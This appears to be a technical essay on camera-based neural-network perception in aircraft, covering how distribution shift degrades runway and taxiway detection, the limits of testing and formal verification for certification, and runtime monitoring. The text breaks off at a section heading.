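# Learned Perception in Aircraft under Distribution Shift, and the Case for Formal Monitoring

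## What does learned perception do in an aircraft, and what must be assured?

Learned perception uses a trained model, usually a neural network, to turn sensor data such as camera images into estimates for operating the aircraft, including where the runway is, how far the aircraft has drifted from a taxiway's centreline, and whether someone is standing on a landing pad. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the correct answers on a large set of labelled examples, and developers then freeze them for use in aircraft. Regulators approve equipment based on evidence about how it will behave in the conditions it will meet, and this evidence is difficult to produce when the behaviour comes from examples.

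### One image, from camera to controls

Landing is the use that published work describes most fully. Aircraft have long been able to land automatically by following radio beams from an instrument landing system (ILS) on the ground, but *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Airbus, gives reasons to use a camera. Aircraft and vehicles on the ground can disturb the ILS signal, so controllers may have to keep areas of the airfield clear during automatic landings, which reduces runway capacity. Landing systems based on satellite navigation ease that problem but can be jammed or spoofed. A camera does not depend directly on either system. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) treats vision as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded or missing.

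A network first detects the runway in a single image from a camera in the aircraft's nose, taken, for example, a few kilometres out, and draws a bounding box (an upright rectangle) around it. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the software then crops the image to that box, a second stage locates the runway's four corners, and a third stage, which uses no machine learning, works out where the aircraft is. Newer detectors, including the one Klushyn and colleagues use, return the box and the corners in one pass.

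The third stage is geometry. Aeronautical databases give the true position of each runway corner. The solver looks for the camera position and orientation (together, the pose) from which those known points would land on the pixels that the network marked. Write $X_k$ for the known position of corner $k$, $\hat{y}_k$ for the pixel location from the network, and $\pi$ for the projection of a point in the world into the image of a camera with rotation $R$ and position $t$. The solver then picks

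$$(\hat{R}, \hat{t}) = \arg\min_{R,t} \sum_k \lVert \hat{y}_k - \pi(X_k, R, t) \rVert^2 .$$

Klushyn and colleagues also weight each term by its corner's estimated uncertainty, so that less certain corners count for less. If the aircraft's inertial sensors supply its orientation, only its position remains unknown, and two well-placed corners can be enough to determine it.

This step magnifies small errors. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that corner errors of more than two pixels can then shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach. A rough calculation shows why. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so if the network makes a runway 12 pixels wide when it should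 be 10 pixels wide at 4 km, the runway appears to be about 3.3 km away.

Close to the ground, the runway's near corners move out of the image, so a solver that relies on corners runs short of points just when the aircraft is about to touch down. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, therefore trained a detector to return the runway's edges as lines as well as its corners, since part of an edge usually stays in view. In their training images, an average of 3.4 of the 4 corners and 4.7 of the 5 lines were visible. They did not measure how much the lines improve the position estimate.

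The position and its stated uncertainty go to a filter, which blends the position with data from satellite navigation, ILS, inertial sensors and the radio altimeter, giving more weight to sources with smaller stated uncertainty. A wrong position therefore does more harm when its stated uncertainty is small. Guidance software compares the blended position with the intended approach path and computes a correction, which the flight controls carry out. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a public set of runway images, surveys recent systems of this kind. Some have been tested in flight or simulator campaigns, and others have closed the whole loop from image to control in simulation.

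Learned perception is used for more than landing. The TaxiNet system uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a centreline on the ground. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests of a detector that looks for people on an air taxi's landing site, so that the aircraft can break off the landing if it finds any. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, describes a camera system that detects other aircraft, including those that carry no equipment to announce their presence.

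### The usual route to approval

For large transport aircraft, the safety target is at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours ($10^{-9}$ per hour), or one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. The industry operates about forty million commercial flights a year, and according to Valentin and colleagues, its fatal accident rate is within one to two orders of magnitude of the target.

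The figure applies to a failure condition, such as loss of control near the ground, and not to each part that might contribute to it. Designers can meet it by combining parts, as long as something else catches the errors of the less reliable ones in time. A perception network therefore doesn't have to be right 999,999,999 times in a billion on its own, but someone has to show what catches its errors and how reliably.

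The evidence for software has a standard form. DO-178C, which governs airborne software, and ARP4754A, which governs the systems around it, assume that engineers can state in advance what the equipment must do. Engineers break aircraft requirements down into system requirements, then software requirements, then code, and they record which requirement and tests each piece of code corresponds to. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests have run. If the tests never run a branch, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements.

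Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, examine how this scheme breaks down when a network replaces the code. The first problem is that no one can refine a requirement such as "find the runway" into "shall" statements about pixels, which is largely why engineers turned to learning in the first place. Traceability also fails, because the smallest detector that Klushyn and colleagues tested has 3.7 million weights, and an engineer cannot match any one of them to the requirement it serves. Structural coverage can still be measured, but it is uninformative because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can yield 100% coverage. Torens and colleagues point out that the DO-178 family takes no account of the dependence on data, and in a network the data determine much of what a specification used to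 define.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a frozen network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. But there is no argument from its design to its behaviour, so developers fall back on scoring it on images held out from training. DO-178C itself warns that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Torens and colleagues cite work arguing that the existing framework should be enough for most low-risk applications, but a network that supplies the aircraft's position during landing is not low-risk.

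### How developers score a detector

The scores come from comparing the network's boxes with correct boxes that people or software drew beforehand. A predicted box rarely fits exactly, so the comparison needs a measure of how close it is. The usual measure is intersection-over-union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect fit.

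Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels. Together the boxes cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 square pixels. The IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67.

If that image belongs to a set of ten, each showing one runway, the detector might draw nine boxes. Seven fit closely, one is the shifted box above, and one is on a stretch of motorway. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real runways that it found. Most applications accept a match at an IoU of 0.5, which the shifted box passes, so precision is 8/9 (89%) and recall is 8/10 (80%). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) requires 0.7 for runway detection because a landing needs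 tighter localisation. The shifted box fails that threshold, so it counts as both a false detection and a missed runway. Precision falls to 7/9 (78%) and recall to 7/10 (70%).

Precision and recall also depend on the confidence threshold. Each box comes with a confidence score, and developers discard boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Raising it generally removes false boxes but also some true ones, so precision improves and recall falls. A quoted precision or recall therefore means little without the IoU rule and confidence threshold used to compute it. Neither score measures position error in metres. A box can pass an IoU threshold of 0.7 and still be several pixels off at one edge, and the geometry above shows how much position error a few pixels can cause at long range.

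### Where the scores hold

A test score measures a network's performance on the images used in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which the training data were collected and those met in operation. Specialists usually distinguish two kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer stays the same, as when haze or a dirty lens obscures a runway that hasn't moved. In a semantic shift, the scene contains something new, such as a kind of vehicle absent from the training images. An input unlike those drawn from the training distribution is called out of distribution (OOD). Networks tend to do worse on such inputs.

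Developers therefore have to state the conditions their assurance covers. EASA (2024), in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, defines two sets of conditions. The operational domain (OD) is the set of operating conditions for which the whole AI-based system is designed. The operational design domain (ODD) applies to the learned component within that system, and specifies the parameter ranges and distributions for which the component is designed. EASA expects the ODD to refine the OD. The ODD may add parameters that are irrelevant to the aircraft as a whole, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. Its ranges are usually the same as the OD's or narrower, though in exceptional cases they may be wider.

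Torens and colleagues' people detector is an example of the difference between an OD and an ODD. The OD of their small test aircraft covered altitudes from 0 to 100 m, speeds up to 15 m/s, and camera tilt up to 45° either way. The detector's ODD was limited to 20 to 50 m, up to 10 m/s, and 10° of tilt, because people shrink to a few pixels at height and motion can blur the picture. At 70 m the aircraft is still flying as intended, but nobody has assured its detector for that altitude.

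The team set those limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. Developers have little else to rely on. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA makes the two domains central but gives developers no further guidance on how to define them.

For landing, much of the answer is geometric. Cappi and colleagues define a "generic landing approach cone" with six parameters. Three give the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, 300 m beyond the start of the runway, and three give its attitude.

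| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Along-track distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway heading) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll (bank) | −10° to 10° |

The cone extends about 390 m to either side of the centreline at its far end, at heights from about 210 to 370 m. It narrows to 10 m either side at the near end, at heights between roughly 6 and 10 m.

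Cappi and colleagues call the cone a system-level ODD and derive from it properties of the image, such as where in the frame a runway can appear. They also add conditions that are not geometric: standard runway markings, only one runway for which the aircraft is in the cone, the whole runway in view, and clear daylight. They required clear daylight because their image-generation tool could not at first produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. An ODD can therefore reflect the limits of the data as much as the needs of the operation. Data gathered for an ODD can also fall outside it. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the same public dataset, about 64%, fell within the cone, and they trained their detector on those alone.

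An aircraft can still leave a stated domain, so a separate component called a runtime monitor checks the system while it runs and reports when a stated condition fails. A pilot or a simpler automatic function can then take over. The cone is easy to monitor because the program only has to compare six numbers with fixed limits, and engineers can verify such a program with ordinary methods. Some monitors use conditions written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing change over time, which can also express how long a limit may be exceeded.

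Even the simple check has two weaknesses. First, Dario and colleagues assume that the aircraft's position comes from a GPS-like sensor, yet much of a camera's appeal is that it still works when satellite navigation does not. Second, the six numbers describe the aircraft, not the image. To test their monitors, they added fog, blur and noise to the test images and altered the brightness, but left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the check on the cone cannot detect any of those changes.

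## Why does learned perception fail when conditions change?

An aircraft can be exactly where it should be in the approach cone while its camera delivers an image unlike anything in the training set. How the network responds depends on how training set its weights. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average error over $n$ labelled examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

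Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. An image missing from the sum does not affect the weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well but give quite different outputs for an image unlike them. The trained network's output for such an image is therefore largely a matter of chance.

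Statistical theory offers a guarantee only about average error. Cima and colleagues show that the mean error in operation stays below the mean error measured during development plus a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. This bound assumes that the development images and the images encountered in flight are independent samples from one distribution. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, add that the usual held-out test does little to check this assumption, because developers normally take the test images from the same collection they train on.

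### How the error rate can rise while the network stays the same

Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 1% of daytime images and 30% of images taken at dusk. If 95% of its images come from daytime and 5% from dusk, its overall error rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.0245,$$

or 2.45%. An operator then moves the aircraft to an evening schedule on which half the landings happen at dusk:

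$$0.50 \times 0.01 + 0.50 \times 0.30 = 0.155.$$

The error rate is now 15.5%, more than six times the 2.45% that a test set with the original mix would have given. The 2.45% figure was correct for that mix. The error rate rose because the mix of daylight and dusk changed, while the network and its error rate in each condition stayed the same.

Dusk images make up only 5% of the original mix but account for about 61% of the errors. Training to minimize the average error does little to correct this. Halving the daytime error, from 1% to 0.5%, lowers the average by just under half a percentage point, the same as cutting the dusk error from 30% to 20.5%. If the training set contains no dusk images, improvement at dusk does not change the training average. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to examine mean errors over separate regions of the operating space, since a good overall mean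 can hide a weak region.

The example is also optimistic because someone has measured the 30%. If nobody has photographed a condition, there is no such figure to use in the calculation.

### What can change

A covariate shift changes the distribution of images, $p(x)$, but not the relation between image and correct answer, $p(y \mid x)$. Low sun throws long shadows across the pavement and can fill the lens with glare. Fog washes out the far end of the runway first. Standing water reflects the sky, so painted markings stand out less. Tyre rubber and wear gradually hide the paint where aircraft touch down. Night changes the image more drastically. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* that the runway keeps its shape after dark but loses its daytime colours and textures, and lights mark its outline.

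Camera faults have a similar effect. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, count noise and defective pixels as covariate shift, alongside weather and lighting. Unlike haze, a smear on the lens travels with the aircraft and stays in the same part of every frame.

Software can sometimes clean up a degraded image, but Cima and colleagues warn against relying on this too much. A program can brighten a very dark image to a standard level, yet the result may hold less information than a picture taken in good light. A brightness check would then pass the image, even though it would still be shifted in some property that nobody is tracking.

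An unfamiliar airport often brings covariate and semantic shift at once, such as desert where the training images had grass, and perhaps a canal or straight road beside the runway. Ferreira and colleagues use "semantic shift" more narrowly than most, for known kinds of object with unfamiliar features, such as people in winter coats when the training images all date from summer. They class entirely new kinds of object separately, as novelty. The type of shift affects what the aircraft can do next. In fog, another sensor may still find the runway. But a traffic detector whose only classes are "aeroplane" and "helicopter" cannot classify a paraglider correctly, however good the image.

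### Incidental cues and misplaced confidence

Training rewards any pattern that lowers the loss, including patterns that have nothing to do with the task. Cima and colleagues repeat a story they call folklore, about a tank detector that relied entirely on the time of day. Such a detector scores well as long as the link between tanks and time of day is the same in the test images as in the training images. They also describe a Daedalean network for spotting aircraft that labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a part with much the same triangular shape as a cone.

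*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a similar weakness in the taxiing network TaxiNet. In simulated runs, the network mistook other runway markings for the centreline, and the system failed as a result. On some runways, a similar view caused no failure at night because lamps along the centreline gave the network a clearer line to follow. A shift can therefore help or harm, depending on the cues the network uses.

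A detector's confidence score can stay high when the cues mislead it. A typical detector computes a raw number $z$ for each candidate box and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A raw value of 2 gives 88% confidence and a value of 6 gives 99.8%. Training fits $z$ to the correct answers only on the training images. In other images, a shape that produces the same internal responses as a runway can get an equally high score. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the scores, used as they are, cannot detect failures. A missed runway is even harder to detect, because without a box there is no score to check.

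Networks also fail on ordinary images. The detector that Dario and colleagues trained was wrong on about 20% of undegraded images of runways it had not been trained on. Some of those images lay outside the approach cone, but errors also occur on inputs that closely resemble the training data. An input on which a particular model is wrong is out of model scope (OMS) for that model, whether or not it looks familiar. A network may also handle an out-of-distribution image correctly, so unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error.

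### Runs of errors, and the control loop

A single wrong frame rarely matters, because the filter downstream blends many frames. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene under the same light, so their errors tend to occur together. Suppose a detector is wrong on 30% of dusk frames because some cause makes it fail throughout 30% of dusk approaches. Ten wrong frames in a row would then occur on 30% of those approaches. If the errors were independent, the chance that ten given frames were all wrong would be about six in a million.

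Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of perception error. An error may be isolated, so that changing a single pixel would restore the right answer, and the next frame is probably fine. Or it may occur because the aircraft is in a region where training data were thin or the task is inherently harder, in which case the next frame is likely to be wrong as well. Standard filters assume that a sensor's errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated over time, which is false for the second kind.

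The effect on averaging is large. Let each frame's position error have a standard deviation $\sigma$, and let any two frames' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ frames then has standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho}\,.$$

With $\sigma$ = 2 m and 25 frames with independent errors, the standard error of the averaged position is 0.4 m. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 between frames, it is 1.8 m, and more frames barely reduce it. A filter that assumes independence would still output 0.4 m, and guidance would rely too heavily on the position estimate.

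Requirements for a landing system refer to durations because perception errors can cluster in time. In their report on a visual landing system, Daedalean and the FAA (the US Federal Aviation Administration) list failures such as detecting the runway too late or losing it temporarily after tracking begins. When tracking is lost, the system extrapolates the aircraft's position for a short period and then stops giving guidance. One of their requirements limits the probability of failing to detect a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds. Calculating that probability from an error rate per image requires knowing how the errors cluster.

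When the network is used for control, its outputs also affect its next inputs. Suppose an aircraft is $y$ metres to the right of the centreline and the network's estimate is always 1 m too high, so that $\hat{y} = y + 1$. The controller steers until the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft 1 m to the left. Now suppose the training set had few images from far off the centreline, and the network registers only half of any real offset, so that $\hat{y} = 0.5y + 1$. The estimate is then zero when the aircraft is 2 m to the left. The fixed error is still 1 m, but the control loop has doubled its effect, and the camera images now come from a position with even less training data.

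Feedback can also reduce the effect of perception errors. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* reports stretches where TaxiNet's estimates were poor but the aircraft stayed safe, probably because the planning software compensated. An image-by-image score, whether good or poor, is therefore not enough to determine how the whole system will behave.

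### The TaxiNet failure analysis of 2020

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to find such failures systematically. The work was a collaboration between two Californian universities and Boeing, which had built TaxiNet as an experimental prototype. TaxiNet's neural network used images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller turned these estimates into steering. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

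The team used the VerifAI toolkit, which chooses the conditions for a test, runs it in a simulator, checks the outcome against a formal requirement and records the result. They varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. They also varied where the aircraft started, by up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 m along the runway, and turned it up to 30° off its heading. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. Boeing did not at first tell the university researchers which images it had trained on, so they could not design tests around known gaps in the training data.

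TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Plotting the results against each condition revealed several causes. The system failed consistently in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 m down the runway, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings.

A third pattern was harder to explain. Performance was poor at two or three in the afternoon under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the image soon after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failures with the true values in place of the network's estimates, and every run passed, so the fault lay in the network and not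 in the controller.

They next retrained the network on new images, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same.

| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

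Since only the choice of images changed, the rise in success rate from 55% to 82% is unusually direct evidence of how much a mismatch between training and operation reduces performance. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the failure at the intersection was harder to fix. Giving the intersection extra weight kept the aircraft on the runway there, though typically still several metres off the line, and made performance worse along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team further trained the network from the table's second row with extra images of the intersection, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%, so adding examples of a known failure evidently does not always fix it.

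The retrained networks also had the advantage of being tested on the conditions that had supplied most of their training images, in the same simulator and on the same runway. Even so, the lowest failure rate was 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### From simulated runways to real ones

Simulators are attractive because real images are expensive to collect by air, and flying in bad conditions to collect them can be dangerous. But simulated images differ from real ones, so simulation can supply conditions missing from the real data while introducing a new distribution shift.

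*LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection; Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2023) is an open dataset for studying the problem. Its training set holds 14,433 images from Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. The images show only 32 runways at 16 airports, with about 450 images per runway, so they are much less varied than one might expect from the total. The test set has 2,221 simulated images of 79 runways, plus a small number of hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

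The dataset is used to test detection of new runways in simulated images and, separately, detection in real footage of runways the network has already seen in simulation. Separating the tests shows whether a detector performs poorly on a new place or on a new kind of image. Both tests cover only clear daylight.

Its successor, *LARD 2.0*, has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 large airports. Its developers fed the same list of aircraft positions to five image generators: three based on satellite imagery (Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator). The images therefore differ mainly in rendering, with nearly constant geometry, which is close to a pure covariate shift. The developers reserved half of the airports for testing and trained eleven detectors of the same design: one on each source alone, one on each combination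 of four, and one on all five.

The detector trained on X-Plane alone did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the other four sources. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which both drape flat satellite pictures over the ground, transferred well to each other but less well to the simulators. Training on all five sources gave the best average performance. However, these tests only measure transfer between artificial images, so a detector that fails on satellite pictures might still work on real camera images.

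Another experiment in *LARD 2.0* suggests that performance need not collapse at the edge of the ODD. *LARD 2.0* labels a runway "extended ODD" if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the normal limits but within twice those limits. A detector trained to find only runways inside the normal limits still found about 57% of the extended ones, while a detector trained to find both kinds found 95% of them. The first detector's training had treated the extended runways as background, so the 57% figure is not a clean measure of failure.

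Chigot and colleagues, at Airbus and a French aerospace university, used real images to measure how night affects learned perception. For training, they had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports and 10,000 synthetic images generated in X-Plane, half day and half night, covering 199 airports. No training set contained a real night image. They tested on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports. They scored the results by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

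| Training images | AP, real day | AP, real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Both, with an added term that aligns real and simulated features | 67.50 | 43.75 |

The detector trained on real daytime images scored about three quarters lower on night images. On a typical night image, it drew no box. Adding simulated images nearly tripled the night score, but it was still about 23 points below the day score.

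It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the night scenes, because the simulated set was also ten times larger and covered 180 more airports, and Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a detector trained on simulated daytime images alone. The 0.37-point difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much with 200 test images from eight airports.

There is less evidence on bad weather. *LARD 2.0* includes only fair weather because some of its sources cannot show anything else, and the fog in the test by Dario and colleagues was artificial. Fritsch and colleagues used real images for their line detector that span day, night and various kinds of weather, with 6,730 training images from 95 airports and 683 test images from ten others. But their main scores are averages over the whole test set, which could hide a weakness in fog or at night, much as the average hid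 the dusk errors in the 95/5 mix.

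## Can testing or proof before flight settle the matter?

One response to results like these is to test the detector in more conditions before flight, prove what can be proved about it, and approve it only if it passes. The alternative is to accept a less trusted network and supervise it in flight with a monitor and a simpler fallback. Cima and colleagues make the strongest case for the first approach, mostly by arguing against the second.

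One difficulty with monitoring is finding a safe fallback. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill, but stopping on a runway in use is dangerous, and an aircraft in the air cannot stop at all. The monitor may also be no easier to build than the network it supervises. Recognising that a vehicle has strayed onto the runway is itself a perception task, so a monitor able to do it could be just as complex. In that case, developers would probably get a more reliable system by putting the same effort into the network. Handing over to the fallback also creates new interactions between components, which developers have to analyse. Even a perfect monitor only detects the network's failures and does not make them less frequent. A landing system that abandons every third approach may be safe, but few airlines would buy it.

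These are good objections, but they favour assurance before flight only if it can supply the guarantee that monitoring lacks.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After a clean test, the largest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would have given a clean test only 5% of the time:

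$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 hours can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about one per 100 hours. Supporting a rate of one per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

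In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA described the same obstacle for conventional software. They also examined whether testing could be shortened by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This method looks even worse for a neural network, because retraining can change every weight at once. Fremont and colleagues saw TaxiNet's success rate fall after they added images of a known failure to its training data.

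Simulators can run many hours in parallel, but this only bounds the failure rate in the simulator. Counting frames instead of hours doesn't help much. Suppose a camera takes 3,000 frames on each approach, and 100 test approaches pass without an error on any frame. If the 300,000 frames were independent trials, the rule of three would bound the error rate at one frame in 100,000. But if the causes of error tend to affect whole approaches, as in the dusk example, there are effectively only 100 trials, and the same rule allows up to 3% of approaches to go wrong.

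The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions tested. If a detector runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, the overall bound is one failure per 1,000 hours. If 5% of those hours were at dusk, the bound for dusk rests on only 150 hours and is one failure per 50 hours. If none were in fog, there is no bound for fog. Developers must also choose the detector's settings before the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing the operating point afterwards can make the detector look more reliable than it is.

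### Sharing the target between components

The network's share of the one-in-a-billion target depends on the system around it. In Cima and colleagues' hazard analysis of a traffic detector that only advises a pilot, a failure is minor if the detector stops working with a warning, but hazardous if it stops without one while another aircraft is on a collision course. The same failure without a warning is catastrophic on an autonomous aircraft.

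Suppose a network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 10,000 hours, and a separate check misses one in 100,000 of those errors. Together they would let through one dangerous error per billion hours. Testers could support the first figure with 30,000 hours free of such errors and the second with 300,000 trials in which the check misses none, which would be expensive but conceivable.

The multiplication is valid only if whatever causes the network's error doesn't also make the check more likely to miss it. If fog causes both to fail together once in a million hours, fog alone makes the combined failure rate a thousand times the target. Butler and Finelli consider the assumption of independence the weak point of redundancy, because measuring how often two reliable components fail together takes about as long as testing the whole system.

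In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood offer a way to avoid estimating that dependence. One channel does the full job and has a low failure rate. The other does only the critical part and is simple enough for analysis to support a claim that it has no faults. Roughly, engineers can then multiply the first channel's failure probability by the probability that the second is imperfect. This suits a small, verifiable monitor much better than a second neural network. However, "perfect" means only that the channel meets its specification, so a check on the approach cone could be perfect and still miss every foggy image.

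### What a proof about a network establishes

Unlike a test, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Neural-network verification starts with a trained network $f$, a set $S$ of inputs and a property $P$, such as "the classifier still reports a runway" or "no corner moves by more than two pixels". The verifier tries to establish that $f(x')$ has the property for every $x'$ in $S$. The usual set starts from one test image $x$ and lets each pixel change independently by up to $\varepsilon$:

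$$S = \{\,x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i\,\}.$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ must then output a value between 0.4 and 1.0. The verifier computes such ranges layer by layer. If even the worst value in the final range satisfies the property, the property is proved for all of the infinitely many images within the input ranges.

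The ranges tend to be too wide, though. If the next layer subtracts $x_1$ from the neuron's output, simple interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.6, but the true range is 0 to 0.4. The calculated range is wider because it includes cases where $x_1$ is 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another. A failed proof may therefore mean that the network has a real weakness or only that the bounds were loose. "Complete" verifiers can determine which is true by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

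*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an early success in aviation, in which the solver Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Those networks are small and take only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, so engineers could write down the set of situations they cared about. Writing down that set is the hard part when the inputs are images.

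For example, suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and that fog mixes each pixel half and half with a grey of 0.8. Tarmac at 0.2 becomes 0.5, so $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 0.3 for the set to include the foggy image. But that set also contains images in which tarmac at 0.2 and grass at 0.4 have both become 0.3, and the edge of the runway has vanished. No detector could find the runway in all of them, so the proof fails however well the detector works in real fog. With a much smaller $\varepsilon$ the proof may succeed, but the set no longer contains the foggy image. An unfamiliar airport is not an altered version of any test image, so there is no $x$ to build a set around.

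### Proofs over modelled image changes

A better set would contain only the images that some physical change can produce. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, construct such a set for camera movement. If the scene is flat, as a runway nearly is, geometry determines where each point appears in the image when the camera shifts or turns. They express each pixel's value as a function of the movement, enclose that function between straight-line segments that provably never cross it, and pass the enclosures to a verifier. This set has a few dimensions instead of one for every pixel.

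They tried the method on a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, trained on LARD without special measures to make it robust. The verifier certified only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of up to 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. These movements are tiny, given that the generic landing cone allows 10° of yaw either way. The classifier doesn't necessarily fail on the other images, because some of the bounds may have been too loose, and robust training might improve the figures. But scale would still be a problem, because covering the cone's ranges of yaw, pitch and roll in steps of 1° takes 3,200 combinations for one position at one runway in one kind of light.

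For landing, the property to verify should concern the aircraft's position. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) criticises earlier work for verifying the corner-finding network without the geometry that turns corners into a position, and only under very slight changes to the image. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies all the keypoints jointly instead of one at a time, which matters because the position depends on their combined errors.

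Other researchers include the control loop in the proof. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) maps the vehicle's state to the images it could produce, and uses that mapping to bound the states the vehicle can reach. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned surrogate, a model that generates the observations possible in each state. Both proofs are only as good as their image models, so they do not cover a wet runway, for example, if the model never generates one.

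### Perception contracts

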